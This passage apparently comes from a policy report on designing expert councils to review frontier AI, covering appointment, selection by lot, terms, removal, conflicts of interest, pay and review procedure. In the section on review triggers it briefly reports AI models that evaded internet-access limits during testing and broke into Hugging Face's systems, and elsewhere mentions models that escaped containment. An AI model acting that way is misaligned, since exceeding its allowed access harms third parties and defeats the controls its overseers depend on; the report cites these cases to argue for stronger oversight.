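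Ukraine objected to the expert nominated by Russia, whom AP identified as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation. Ukraine's delegate said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not vote against him alone. It abstained on the whole list, even though it had joined a European statement welcoming the panel.

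Voting on a single list lets the Secretary-General balance 40 people by field, region and gender, a balance that would be lost if the Assembly struck out a few of them. Separate votes would also let a majority of governments reject experts from countries they dislike. But a single list makes it nearly impossible to stop one bad appointment, since a government would have to reject 39 acceptable people as well. Eight days is also little time to check the backgrounds of 40 people. The UN could keep the single vote and address these problems by publishing a provisional list, taking written objections to individuals for a month and answering them before the list became final.

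The UN panel's members elect their own leaders without anyone's approval, but one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. In March 2026 they chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and the journalist Maria Ressa, from the Philippines. The UN and EU panels share some members, including Bengio, even though they drew thousands of applicants between them.

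### How Google's council collapsed

Google itself held every power listed in the table. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced the eight members of Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March. They were to meet four times that year and advise on subjects such as facial recognition. Most were academics. The others were a former American diplomat, Dyan Gibbens, who headed a drone company, and Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation.

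Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher and one of the eight, wrote in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (2019) that Google said it had chosen people who knew things its own staff did not, came from a broad range of backgrounds, and would criticise it bluntly while still listening to each other. These are sensible criteria, but Google had not published them when it named the members. Several experts in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* criticised this kind of secrecy, and one, Ellen Pao, faulted the company for not telling the members who else would serve.

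The council collapsed within days. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, said he was declining his seat. Fortune (2019) reported that on 1 April a group of employees published an open letter demanding James's removal and calling her views anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant. More than 2,400 employees eventually signed the petition against her, according to O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*. IANS's *Google's AI board dissolved within a week of birth* reported that Gibbens's appointment also reopened old divisions in the company. Google had earlier dropped a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after staff protested. Google closed the council on 4 April.

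The protesters objected mainly to James's values. A council that judges acceptable risk needs members with different values, and Bryson, who describes herself as a liberal, thought it made sense to include a range of political views. But Google had never said publicly which seats were for technical knowledge and which were for a range of opinion, so it had no stated principle for defending or withdrawing the appointment.

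Google's council also had no announced procedure for removing a member. If Google had dropped James, the other members would have learned that they could lose their seats over a staff petition, and if it had kept her, more of them might have left. Google avoided that choice by closing the council, but this also ended the council's work, including a full day the members were due to spend testing a draft policy on facial recognition. A few weeks of public comment on a provisional list would probably have exposed the dispute before anyone took a seat, though that might not have settled it.

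### Who should appoint

When one person appoints the council, appointments are quick and everyone knows whom to blame for a bad choice, but the council depends on that person's judgement. In the same week that the Commission announced its panel, critics worried about a conflict of interest in its president Ursula von der Leyen's choice of the chair of the engineering company Siemens as an adviser on industrial AI, as Haeck reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (2026).

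Dividing the appointments among several people or institutions makes it harder for any one of them to control the council. In Italy, for example, the president, parliament and the senior courts each choose five of the constitutional court's 15 judges.

Dividing appointments among several officials makes a corrupt majority less likely, but it makes it more likely that at least one member is corrupt. Suppose each official has a 20 per cent chance of being corrupt, and that corrupt officials appoint only corrupt members and honest officials only honest ones. If one official fills all nine seats, the chance of a corrupt majority is 20 per cent. If three officials fill three seats each, at least two of them must be corrupt to produce a majority, and the chance falls to 10.4 per cent. With nine officials filling one seat each, it falls to about 2 per cent. But the chance of having at least one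 corrupt member rises from 20 per cent with one official to 49 per cent with three and 87 per cent with nine.

The calculation assumes that the officials are independent of one another. If they all belong to the same party or depend on the same donor, three of them may be little better than one. Dividing appointments among several officials can also leave seats empty, because they neglect the task or one of them benefits from a weak council. A charter can set a deadline after which someone else fills the seat.

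A self-renewing council chooses its own new members, as most national science academies do. This prevents ministers and companies from packing it, and the members usually know who is good in their field. But they may choose friends, former students and people who think as they do, and outsiders have no way to correct this. The arrangement is particularly dangerous if, say, five of nine members become corrupt, because they can then pick every successor and the council may never recover.

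Scientific academies can also nominate candidates for someone else to appoint. They are good at judging research and rarely have a product awaiting approval. They are weaker at finding young specialists in a new field because they tend to reward long careers. Cooke's finding that reputation does not predict accuracy also applies to their choices. Some academies depend on government money or have many members with industry ties.

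Separating nomination from appointment limits both sides. Under American pesticide law, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency chooses a seven-member scientific panel from 12 nominees, six from the National Institutes of Health and six from the National Science Foundation. The agency's head can appoint only nominees, and neither institution can force a particular person on the agency. The length of the list affects how much power each side has. With seven names for seven seats, the nominators would in effect appoint the panel, while with 70 names the agency's head could probably find seven allies.

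### Selection by lot

A council could choose its members at random, as courts choose jurors. Somebody would first assemble a pool of candidates who meet published qualifications, and a public draw would then pick the members. No official could give a seat to a friend, and a company could not know in advance which candidates to try to influence.

Suppose the pool has 100 candidates, 20 of them corrupt, and the draw picks nine. The chance of drawing exactly k corrupt members is

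C(20, k) × C(80, 9 − k) ÷ C(100, 9),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. This gives the following probabilities:

| Corrupt members among the nine | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2% |
| 1 | 30.5% |
| 2 | 31.7% |
| 3 | 18.0% |
| 4 | 6.1% |
| 5 or more | 1.5% |

Corrupt members would have a majority in about one draw out of 68, but at least one would get a seat in about 88 per cent of draws. Selection by lot therefore protects decisions that need a majority, but does little to prevent harm that one member can cause alone, such as leaking a company's secrets to a competitor or slanting a report that only she drafts. A council chosen by lot should assume that it has a corrupt member and avoid giving anyone sole charge of a case.

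If each draw has a 1.5 per cent chance of producing a corrupt majority, a council that redrew all its members every three years would have about a 14 per cent chance of at least one corrupt majority in 30 years, after ten draws.

The result also depends heavily on the pool. With 10 corrupt candidates out of 100, the chance of a corrupt majority is about 0.04 per cent, but it rises to 9 per cent with 30 and 26 per cent with 40. Someone who wants to control the council would therefore try to control the pool. If 20 of the original 100 candidates were corrupt and a company got 20 friendly ones added, 40 out of 120 would be corrupt, and the chance of a corrupt majority would rise from 1.5 to nearly 14 per cent. The people who screen candidates for a lottery need at least as much independence as those who appoint members directly, and they should publish the pool and their reasons for rejecting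 anyone.

A simple draw can also leave out needed expertise. If ten of the 100 candidates are biosecurity specialists, a random draw of nine members will include none of them 37 per cent of the time. The council could avoid this by holding a separate draw for each subject. If a fifth of the candidates for every seat were corrupt, the chance of a corrupt majority would be about 2 per cent, only slightly higher than with a single draw. The greater difficulty is that some subjects have few qualified people. If only six specialists are eligible for the biosecurity seat, a company can befriend all six before the draw.

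Drawing lots also gives an outstanding candidate the same chance as one who barely qualifies. This matters little if the qualifications are strict, but strict qualifications shrink the pool. A founder might therefore let academies and professional bodies nominate people for each subject, have an independent committee check them, and draw the members from those who pass. The same draw could put the remaining candidates in order as a reserve list, so that nobody could choose a replacement to suit a pending case.

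### Terms and reappointment

If all members' terms end on the same day, whoever appoints their successors can replace the entire council at once, and the council could lose most of its experience. Both AI panels have this weakness. The UN members' terms all end on 11 February 2029, and the EU members' terms end together in 2028, though the Commission can renew them.

Staggered terms end at different times. A nine-member council could have nine-year terms, with one seat falling vacant each year. An official who held office for four years would then fill four seats, one short of a majority. With three-year terms and three vacancies a year, the same official would fill six of the nine seats by the second year. The first members can draw lots for terms of different lengths to start the rotation. A replacement should serve only the rest of the departing member's term, as the EU regulation provides,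 so that resignations don't disturb the schedule.

Long terms suit some fields better than others. A member who joined an AI council in 2017 for a nine-year term would have taken her seat before OpenAI released its first GPT model. She might have kept up with the field, but the people who drafted the charter could not have relied on that. Very short terms waste time. The EU panel first met in person on 23 November 2026, almost six months into a two-year term, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had already met online and contributed questions for the AI Office to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. Terms of three or four years are probably a reasonable compromise for an AI council. Staggering gives weaker protection when terms are short, so it is preferable to have more than one appointer.

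A member who hopes for reappointment has a reason to please whoever grants it, especially in her last year. The EU regulation lets the Commission renew members' terms without limit, though the chair and vice-chair can be renewed in those posts only once. A single non-renewable term removes the incentive, but the council then loses good members just when they know the work best. A charter that allows one renewal could give that decision to someone other than the original appointer, or make it depend on attendance and completed work, which are easier to check than the quality of a member's opinions.

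### Removal for stated cause

A fixed term protects members only if nobody can end it at will. In American law, whoever appoints an official can ordinarily dismiss them unless a statute says otherwise. In 2025, the US health secretary removed every member of the federal vaccine committee at once. A for-cause removal rule allows dismissal only on grounds listed in the charter, typically serious misconduct, a hidden conflict of interest, a breach of confidentiality, long absence or incapacity. The list should exclude members' opinions and votes and avoid phrases vague enough to cover them.

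Under the regulation governing the EU panel, the Commission may dismiss an expert who resigns, breaks the rules on independence or breaches confidentiality. The call for candidates added members "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations". That wording might cover someone who is seriously ill or never attends, but an impatient official could also apply it to someone who keeps disagreeing. The regulation is the binding text, so a dismissal on the broader ground alone would be open to challenge. The dismissal clauses do not mention a hearing, although EU law generally gives people a right to be heard before an authority acts against them.

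The UN resolution has no removal clause. This may protect members from governments that dislike their findings, but it also leaves no clear procedure if, for example, someone proved that a member had a serious undisclosed conflict of interest. The Assembly could presumably respond with a new resolution, and it may reconsider the panel's terms of reference in 2027, before the members' terms end. Either way, up to 193 governments would decide the question in a political vote.

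A better procedure would separate the accusation from the decision. The chair or the appointing authority could bring a written charge, the member could reply, and a retired judge or an independent tribunal could decide whether the facts met one of the listed grounds. The charter would need to let the tribunal suspend a member in urgent cases, such as a suspected leak, or the procedure would be too slow to prevent harm. Whoever brought the charge should have no say in choosing the replacement. Otherwise an official could gain a friendly vote by removing a difficult member, even on valid grounds.

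## Conflicts of interest, pay and funding

A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias a member's judgement, or reasonably appear to. Many of the people who know enough about frontier AI to judge it have worked for a developer, have taken its research money or might want a job there later. A hidden conflict can be grounds for removing a member, but most conflicts are not hidden, so a council needs rules for the ties it knows about. It also has to pay its members and staff without creating new conflicts.

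### From disclosure to cooling-off periods

Suppose one of the two security specialists on a nine-member council owns $40,000 worth of shares in a company whose model the council is about to review. The mildest rule is disclosure, under which she declares the shares and the council's staff publish the declaration. Colleagues can then allow for her possible bias, and a journalist can check whether she left anything out. Disclosure involves little more than paperwork and some loss of privacy, but it lets her keep the shares and her vote.

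Under a recusal rule, a council member with a conflict of interest withdraws from the case. That keeps her bias out of the decision, but the council also loses her knowledge, which can be worse if nobody else shares it. A committee advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once discussed the heart risks of a diabetes drug without a cardiologist, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict (Lurie and colleagues, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure*, 2006).

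Recusal also works badly when a conflict touches most of the agenda. In 2026 Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, took a job at Anthropic. Officials had agreed in August that he could remain chair if he recused himself from decisions that might benefit the company, according to a letter from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). Much of ARIA's research involves AI, as Chi Onwurah MP pointed out in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the government whether any conflict would be too significant for recusal. Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the job became public. The government also ruled out any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic during his two-month handover, so the conflict restricted the agency as well as its chair. McDonald expressed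 confidence in the safeguards but did not say when a conflict would be too large for recusal.

A waiver system bans conflicts of interest but allows exceptions. An official may let a security specialist with a conflict vote if the council's need for her knowledge outweighs the risk of bias. This keeps rare experts available, but exceptions can become routine, and the official can grant them only to members whose views he likes. In the early 2000s the FDA automatically excluded advisers who had invested more than $100,000, or more than 15 per cent of their wealth, in an affected company. It could let people with smaller holdings take part, and until 2002 it typically announced only that they had a waiver.

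An exclusion rule bars anyone with a listed tie from the council. It leaves less room for favouritism and avoids an argument at every meeting, but it shrinks a pool of candidates that is already small in some subjects. The charter can instead require shareholders to sell their shares before they join. This lets the council keep a specialist while removing her financial interest. She bears the cost, which may include a tax bill, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell at all. A sale also does not remove friendships, loyalty to a former team or hopes of a job.

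To limit conflicts of interest over a member's next job, a charter needs a cooling-off period, a required gap between serving on the council and working for a reviewed party. The same rule can also apply to people joining the council from a company. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) describes a move with almost no gap. The physicist Christopher Stubbs had advised Harvard's largest faculty on generative AI and helped it get access to models including Anthropic's Claude. Less than three weeks after the faculty announced that he was leaving that role, Anthropic announced that he had joined the trust that appoints most of its board. Nothing in the story suggests that the prospect of joining the trust affected his advice, but a one-year gap would have made that question much less pressing.

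Cooling-off periods have a serious drawback in AI, because someone who has been away from a leading laboratory for two years may no longer know how its newest systems work. A ban on jobs after council service also deters younger specialists, who have most of their careers ahead of them, unless the council pays them while the ban lasts.

### What candidates for the EU panel must declare

The EU panel excludes people with current ties to AI providers and handles other ties case by case. The European Commission presumably meant paid work when it banned any "contractual relationship" with a provider, since a literal reading would exclude everyone who pays for a chatbot.

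The table shows how an imaginary university researcher in computer security might fill in the panel's declaration of interests.

| Interest | Period | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, consultancy, unpaid posts and legal work in the field | Past five years | Worked for an AI developer until 2023 |
| A part in an organisation's decisions, or a vote on its scientific advisory body | Past five years | None |
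| Research support for her or her institution | Past five years | Free computing time from a cloud company |
| Investments above €10,000 in one company, or 5 per cent of its votes | Current | Nothing to declare (she has €8,000 in a chipmaker) |
| Patents and other intellectual property that the panel's work might affect | Current | A patent on detecting intruders |
| Expert testimony, or posts in which she defended an interest or opinion | Past five years | Testified for a software company in court |
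| Interests of her spouse, children and parents | No fixed period | Her husband works for the same AI developer |
| Anything else that could seem to undermine her independence | No fixed period | None |

None of these answers disqualifies her automatically. Commission staff decide whether an interest amounts to a conflict, and if it does, the Commission can reject her or appoint her with restrictions. It might keep her out of certain meetings, stop her from drafting certain opinions, or make her abstain from discussions and votes. It would be sensible to keep her out of anything that concerns her husband's employer. She must update the form when her circumstances change, and the Commission publishes the form if it appoints her.

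The form covers far more than money, and its questions about research support include ties that many academics would not think to mention. But it has no column for amounts, so a reader may be unable to tell a grant of €1,000 from one of €1 million. Someone with €9,000 in each of ten AI companies would not have to declare any of the €90,000 under investments. The definition of close family leaves out siblings and partners who are neither married nor in a registered relationship. Candidates could disclose all of this under the last question, but only if they thought it worth mentioning.

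The call also sets no cooling-off period, so a person who left an AI company the day before applying could be eligible. The Commission would see the job on the form, however, and might reject her for it.

### How conflicts affected votes on medicines

The best evidence on whether such ties change decisions comes from the FDA's drug committees, because their members vote in public and declare their interests. Lurie and colleagues, who worked for the consumer group Public Citizen, read the transcripts of 221 meetings held by 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. Public Citizen was not neutral, since it had threatened to sue the FDA in 2001 to obtain fuller disclosure. At least one voting participant declared a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings. Of all attendances by voting participants, 28 per cent involved a conflict, while committee members were recused in only about 1 per cent of their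 attendances.

Lurie and colleagues tested whether members with conflicts of interest were more likely to vote favourably. They chose one yes-or-no question about a product from each of 76 meetings, left out unanimous votes, and compared members with and without ties at the same meeting. Members with a tie to any affected company were 10 per cent more likely to vote for the drug (95 per cent confidence interval 3 to 17 per cent). This is a relative increase, for example from 50 to 55 per cent.

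The effect appeared among members with ties to competitors, who were 20 per cent more likely to support the drug, although they might have been expected to want it to fail. The researchers had only 11 usable meetings for ties to the drug's own maker, and the result was too uncertain to show an effect in either direction. They suggest that any industry tie may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to industry, in which case the money may not have caused the votes.

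Removing everyone with a conflict of interest would have made the vote less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and no different at 4, but would not have reversed the result at any of them. However, at a 2005 meeting on three painkillers, outside the study period, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three off the market if members with conflicts had been excluded. Of the votes by people who had taken consulting fees from the makers, 93 per cent favoured the drugs, compared with 56 per cent of the other votes.

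*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with ties only to the drug's maker from members who also had ties to the maker's competitors. The table converts the paper's odds ratios into percentages, assuming a member without ties would vote yes half the time.

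| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a yes vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 54% |
| Only to the maker | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 60% |
| On an advisory board, for the maker only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 83% |

The 10-point increase for members tied only to the maker matches a figure that Pham-Kanter, now publishing as Genevieve Kanter, later gave at a conference, according to AJMC's *ISPOR Panelists Ask Can the FDA Advisory Committee Process Be Strengthened*. She concluded that exclusive ties are associated with bias and that ties to several firms are not. The second conclusion is less certain, because a result of 1.16 that falls short of statistical significance doesn't rule out a modest bias. Her study also can't show whether the ties or the bias came first, since a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already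 like its approach.

A small calculation helps explain how ties can affect votes yet rarely change results. Suppose nine members vote independently, each with a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, so that a majority for yes is also 50 per cent likely. If an ordinary tie raises one member's chance to 60 per cent, the chance of a majority rises only to about 53 per cent, because her vote matters only when the other eight are split evenly. With three such members, it rises to 58 per cent. If instead one member has a seat on the company's advisory board and an 83 per cent chance of voting yes, it rises to 59 per cent, slightly more than with three ordinary ties. The real effect could be larger, since members also persuade each other.

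These studies covered ties that existed at the time of the vote. *Hidden Conflicts?* (Piller, 2018), an investigation for the journal *Science*, examined later payments to 107 doctors who had advised the FDA on 28 drugs approved between 2008 and 2014. Most received money for travel, consulting or research from the makers of those drugs or from competing firms. Twenty-six of the doctors each received more than $100,000, and seven of those received more than $1 million.

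Medical Xpress (2018) summarized the investigation and reported the oncologist Vinay Prasad's view that such payments might not be rewards for votes, but that advisers still had good career reasons to stay on friendly terms with companies. This is a fair reading, because companies pay prominent doctors whether or not they have sat on a committee, and the investigation did not compare these 107 with similar doctors who had never served on one. It also looked only at drugs that won approval, so it could not show whether doctors who voted against a product later earned less. But the FDA's conflict rules were not designed to prevent these later ties, and a company doesn't need to promise anything if every adviser knows such work is available.

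Rules written for experts can also miss lay members. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, argue that the FDA has paid less attention to these members, who may be active in groups that drug companies fund. Lurie and colleagues found similar ties among speakers in the public part of meetings. In at least 32 cases, a patient group's speaker acknowledged that the group had funding from a company with a stake in the outcome. A council that gives lay members full seats should therefore ask them about the organisations they belong to as well as their own income.

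### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure rests on the assumption that people who learn about a conflict will correct for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students guessed the value of the coins in a series of jars, which they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers could look at the jars up close and then suggest a value. Guessers earned more for accuracy. Some advisers also earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. Some of the guessers whose advisers had this conflict were told about it.

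Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, compared with about $20 for those with an undisclosed conflict and about $24 for those with a disclosed one. Students who knew about the conflict guessed about $6 below the advice they received, while those who did not know guessed about $3 below it. But because the advice was $4 higher when the conflict was disclosed, the students who knew still guessed higher, at about $18 instead of $17, and disclosure left the students worse off and the advisers better off.

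The experimenters suggested two reasons for the higher advice. An adviser who expects others to discount her suggestion may exaggerate to compensate, and she may also feel that exaggerating is more acceptable once they have had fair warning. The same three researchers found further support for both in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Later work showed that the effects of disclosure depend on the setting. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after she disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow her advice, because refusing would imply that they thought she was dishonest. People felt less pressure when a third party disclosed the conflict or when they could decide in private. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reported a more encouraging result. When advisers could choose whether to have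 a conflict, many avoided one because they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved.

The FDA's experience gives little reason to expect much from disclosure alone, even though council members, unlike students guessing at coins, can check each other's claims and have reputations to lose. In January 2002 the agency began to require more detail about conflicts at meetings on specific products. Members complied almost completely, but Lurie and colleagues found little change in how many had conflicts or withdrew. The new rules did not require the names of competing companies, and the share of conflicts for which the public heard the competitor's name fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent.

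A council should still require disclosure, because no other rule can work if nobody knows about members' ties. The experiments suggest that a staff member should read out each member's interests, so that colleagues don't feel they are insulting the member by discounting her view. Candidates should see the disclosure form before they apply, while they can still sell shares or give up a consultancy.

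### The dispute over the UN panel

The UN's AI panel relies mainly on disclosure to manage conflicts of interest. The General Assembly's resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts when they are nominated, and members to keep doing so after appointment. It does not require the UN to publish these disclosures, and it does not specify what should happen when a member has a conflict. The UN says that the disclosures, together with the rule that members serve in a personal capacity, help keep the panel's advice impartial.

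Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. They include Joelle Barral, a research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a scientist at a Microsoft laboratory that works on humanitarian and environmental uses of AI (Dawn, *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, 2026). The EU's rules would have kept them off its panel. Even if members promise to serve in a personal capacity, their employers still decide on their promotions. Some of these companies have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research.

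The main risk from the four members is that one of them drafts the part of a report that affects her employer. Four people cannot control a panel of 40, and the panel does not approve products. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed allowing at most three experts with industry ties in each working group. Three people could still dominate a small group, so the panel should also decide which topics each member may write about.

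Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, criticised the panel's report for naming its donors without giving the amounts or conditions of their funding. The donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The report also contained no declarations of members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture. They noted that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. They wanted the UN panel to publish its declarations and set up a similar committee, with rules on recusal. They also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money would be linked to a particular piece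 of work.

The article disclosed that the critics had ties of their own. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN body that proposed the panel, and the website that published the criticism had received grants from the Omidyar Network. These ties don't weaken the complaint about missing amounts, because anyone can check it against the report.

The dispute sharpened in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), a Byline Times investigation, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. A tie to someone who finances an AI company is usually weaker than a salary from the company itself, and the acknowledgement does not necessarily mean that the UN had been careless. According to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026), the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nominating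 them and agreed on measures such as recusal where necessary. But the public cannot judge whether those measures were adequate without knowing which ties they covered. The UN would settle much of the dispute by publishing the declarations and a line on how it dealt with each conflict.

### One scientist in several roles

Kahl's main subject is Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU panel and has held several roles in Britain. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. Mila would supply staff for the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that the government had commissioned and Bengio chaired. The government's first reason for choosing Mila was the institute's relationship with him. This made practical sense, since the writers needed to answer to the chair.

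In July 2025 Bengio also joined the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 the fund was supporting 60 projects, including one he leads at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. LawZero received a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months.

When members of the House of Lords asked about these arrangements, the government replied that the advisory board has no part in choosing which projects get money. The grant covers LawZero's staff costs and overheads and is not a payment to Bengio. A minister said that officials had assessed the Mila contract for possible conflicts, as the law requires, and that they had no legal duty to publish the assessment. The government did not answer when asked which interests the board's members had declared and whether any had recused themselves.

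The reply addresses the most serious worry, that an adviser might help choose his own project, but leaves open whether board members influenced the fund's priorities in ways that suited their own research. The government published the first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, so members could have shaped the call only if the government had consulted them earlier. Kahl presents these as questions for the government and does not accuse Bengio of anything. He argues more generally that officials check one contract, grant or appointment at a time, so each can pass without anyone considering how the roles affect each other.

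The UK AI Security Institute, which runs the fund, says its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic. Support from such a fund is a much weaker tie than a consultancy, but a council that reviews those companies' models should know about it. A form like the EU's would list these roles in one place, because it covers unpaid posts and research support from governments and nonprofits as well as companies. The council's staff could then ask whether a member would be judging the work of anyone who funds her or anyone she helps to fund.

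### Do strict rules exclude the best experts?

The same qualifications that make experts useful to the FDA often lead to ties with drug companies, as the Searle Civil Justice Institute observed when it set up a task force on the agency's committees. Critics of strict rules argue that a committee without these people will make worse decisions. Their objection is probably stronger for AI than for medicine, because academic doctors can run drug trials at a hospital, but few universities can afford to train a frontier model, and companies keep many of their methods secret.

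Companies also look for good advisers, so council members with ties to companies may be more skilled than their replacements. The council could make more mistakes if it replaced a well-informed member who leans slightly towards approval with an impartial one who misreads the tests.

There is evidence that councils can have fewer conflicts of interest, though. Seven of the 16 drug committees that Lurie and colleagues studied kept their conflict rates at or below 20 per cent, while the highest rate was 51 per cent. The fields they covered may explain some of that difference, but it suggests that efforts to avoid conflicts help. The European Commission also filled all 60 seats on its AI panel while barring current employees and contractors of AI providers. Former employees could apply, so the panel could still include people with experience inside those companies.

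A council can also learn from current employees without giving them a vote. It can question a company's engineers, let them correct factual errors and invite experts from a competing company to explain a technique. Members still need enough knowledge to tell when a witness is wrong.

A council member who consults for several AI companies could treat them all equally and still be too lenient towards the whole industry. The council's usual task is to decide whether a powerful model is safe enough to release, and the companies may share an interest in a lenient standard. Pham-Kanter's results might seem to support allowing members with several such ties, since the ties could balance each other out, but this would be reasonable only if the council had to choose between competitors.

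A council that can block a release should probably exclude current employees, shareholders and paid advisers of any frontier developer. Former employees could join after about a year and sit out cases involving their old employer for longer. Research grants and free computing are so common that excluding everyone who has had them would do more harm than good, so disclosure and recusal would be better for those. If the council still can't find, say, a second biosecurity specialist, someone other than the reviewed party could grant a waiver for a fixed period and publish the reason. A council that only summarises published research can have looser rules, because no single member's vote decides anything and outsiders can check its sources.

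### Paying members and staff

Unpaid service favours people whose employers let them do the work on company time, even though it looks independent. The UN panel does not pay its members. A professor with a heavy teaching load may have to do panel work in the evenings, while a technology company can easily give an employee a day a week for it.

The EU panel pays members only when they lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs jointly with the Commission's research centre, chooses the members for each task after consulting the chair. Members who want more paid work therefore have a small reason not to annoy the secretariat. Equal pay for every member, with extra payments that follow a published rota, would avoid this. The charter should fix the rate for each member's full term, so that nobody can raise or cut it in response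 to a decision. The pay should be high enough to compensate members for time taken from other work, but not so high that losing the seat would ruin them, because they may then become too cautious towards whoever controls reappointment.

The reviewed party is often the only one willing to fund the council. Meta dealt with this by putting a trust between itself and its Oversight Board. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust, and it added $150 million in 2022. The trustees manage the money, and members and staff get their pay through the trust's structure rather than directly from Meta, so the company cannot cut off their pay when the board rules against it. Under the board's charter, the trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for her content decisions.

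The trust gives less protection over a longer period. Meta selected the first trustees, and its first contribution was meant to last about six years. As the money runs down, everyone on the board knows that Meta can provide more. A permanent endowment would solve this, but a council that costs $10 million a year would need about $250 million if it could safely spend 4 per cent of the fund annually. A cheaper option is a rolling commitment, under which the company must always keep the next five years' budget in the trust. The company could still stop contributing, but the members would have five years of funding left and the public would have time to notice.

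When a law creates the council, a compulsory levy is simpler. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates, and a company cannot refuse to pay because it dislikes a decision. A council on AI could charge every large developer by a published formula, based on revenue for example. The formula should not depend on how many models the council approves, because that would give the council a financial reason to approve them.

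Staff need similar protection, because they often spend more time on a case than members do. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the AI panel's secretariat alone, because UN agencies compete with one another for money and influence over AI. That office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from two other agencies. The United Nations says that the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, but Tucker and colleagues want a firmer separation. A council should hire and promote its own staff and pay them from its own budget. An analyst on loan from a ministry or an AI company will usually return there, so she has reason to think about her next boss while she writes. Staff should therefore complete the same declarations and observe the same cooling-off periods as members.

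## How a review runs, from submission to written opinion

Suppose an AI company wants to release a new model in about six weeks, and the eleven-member council from the earlier example must give its opinion first. The council could divide up the time like this:

| Working days | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check that the submission is complete | Secretariat and one evaluator |
| 4 | Choose two lead members who have no conflict of interest | Chair |
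| 5–18 | Read logs, question the company's staff, repeat the most important tests | Lead members and analysts |
| 19 | Hear the company, outside experts and affected groups | Full council |
| 20–24 | Draft the opinion | Lead members |
| 25–26 | Point out factual errors and trade secrets | Company |
| 27–30 | Discuss, revise and adopt the opinion | Full council |

Having two lead members from different fields means nobody has sole charge of the case. The secretariat's analysts can write the factual parts, but if they also write the conclusions, the members will probably adjust the analysts' judgement rather than form their own.

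The charter should say which events start a review, because a company that can choose will tend to submit the cases it expects to win. Planned releases should start one, but some risks arise earlier. In 2026, OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside testers had mostly examined models shortly before release and through an external interface, so they saw little of how companies controlled models internally. A council that reviewed only releases would also have seen little of those controls. The charter should therefore also cover serious incidents and the first large-scale use of a new model inside the company.

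For a release, the company should hand over the model itself, with and without its safeguards, along with all test results, reports of past incidents and a plan for withdrawing the model if something goes wrong. A senior executive should sign a statement that the submission includes everything the company's safety staff considered important. This won't prevent omissions, but it makes deliberate ones easier to prove later.

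The secretariat can check within a few days that every required document is there. It is much harder to notice a danger the company has overlooked, as a reactor case from 2020 shows.

### The reactor committee and the boron problem

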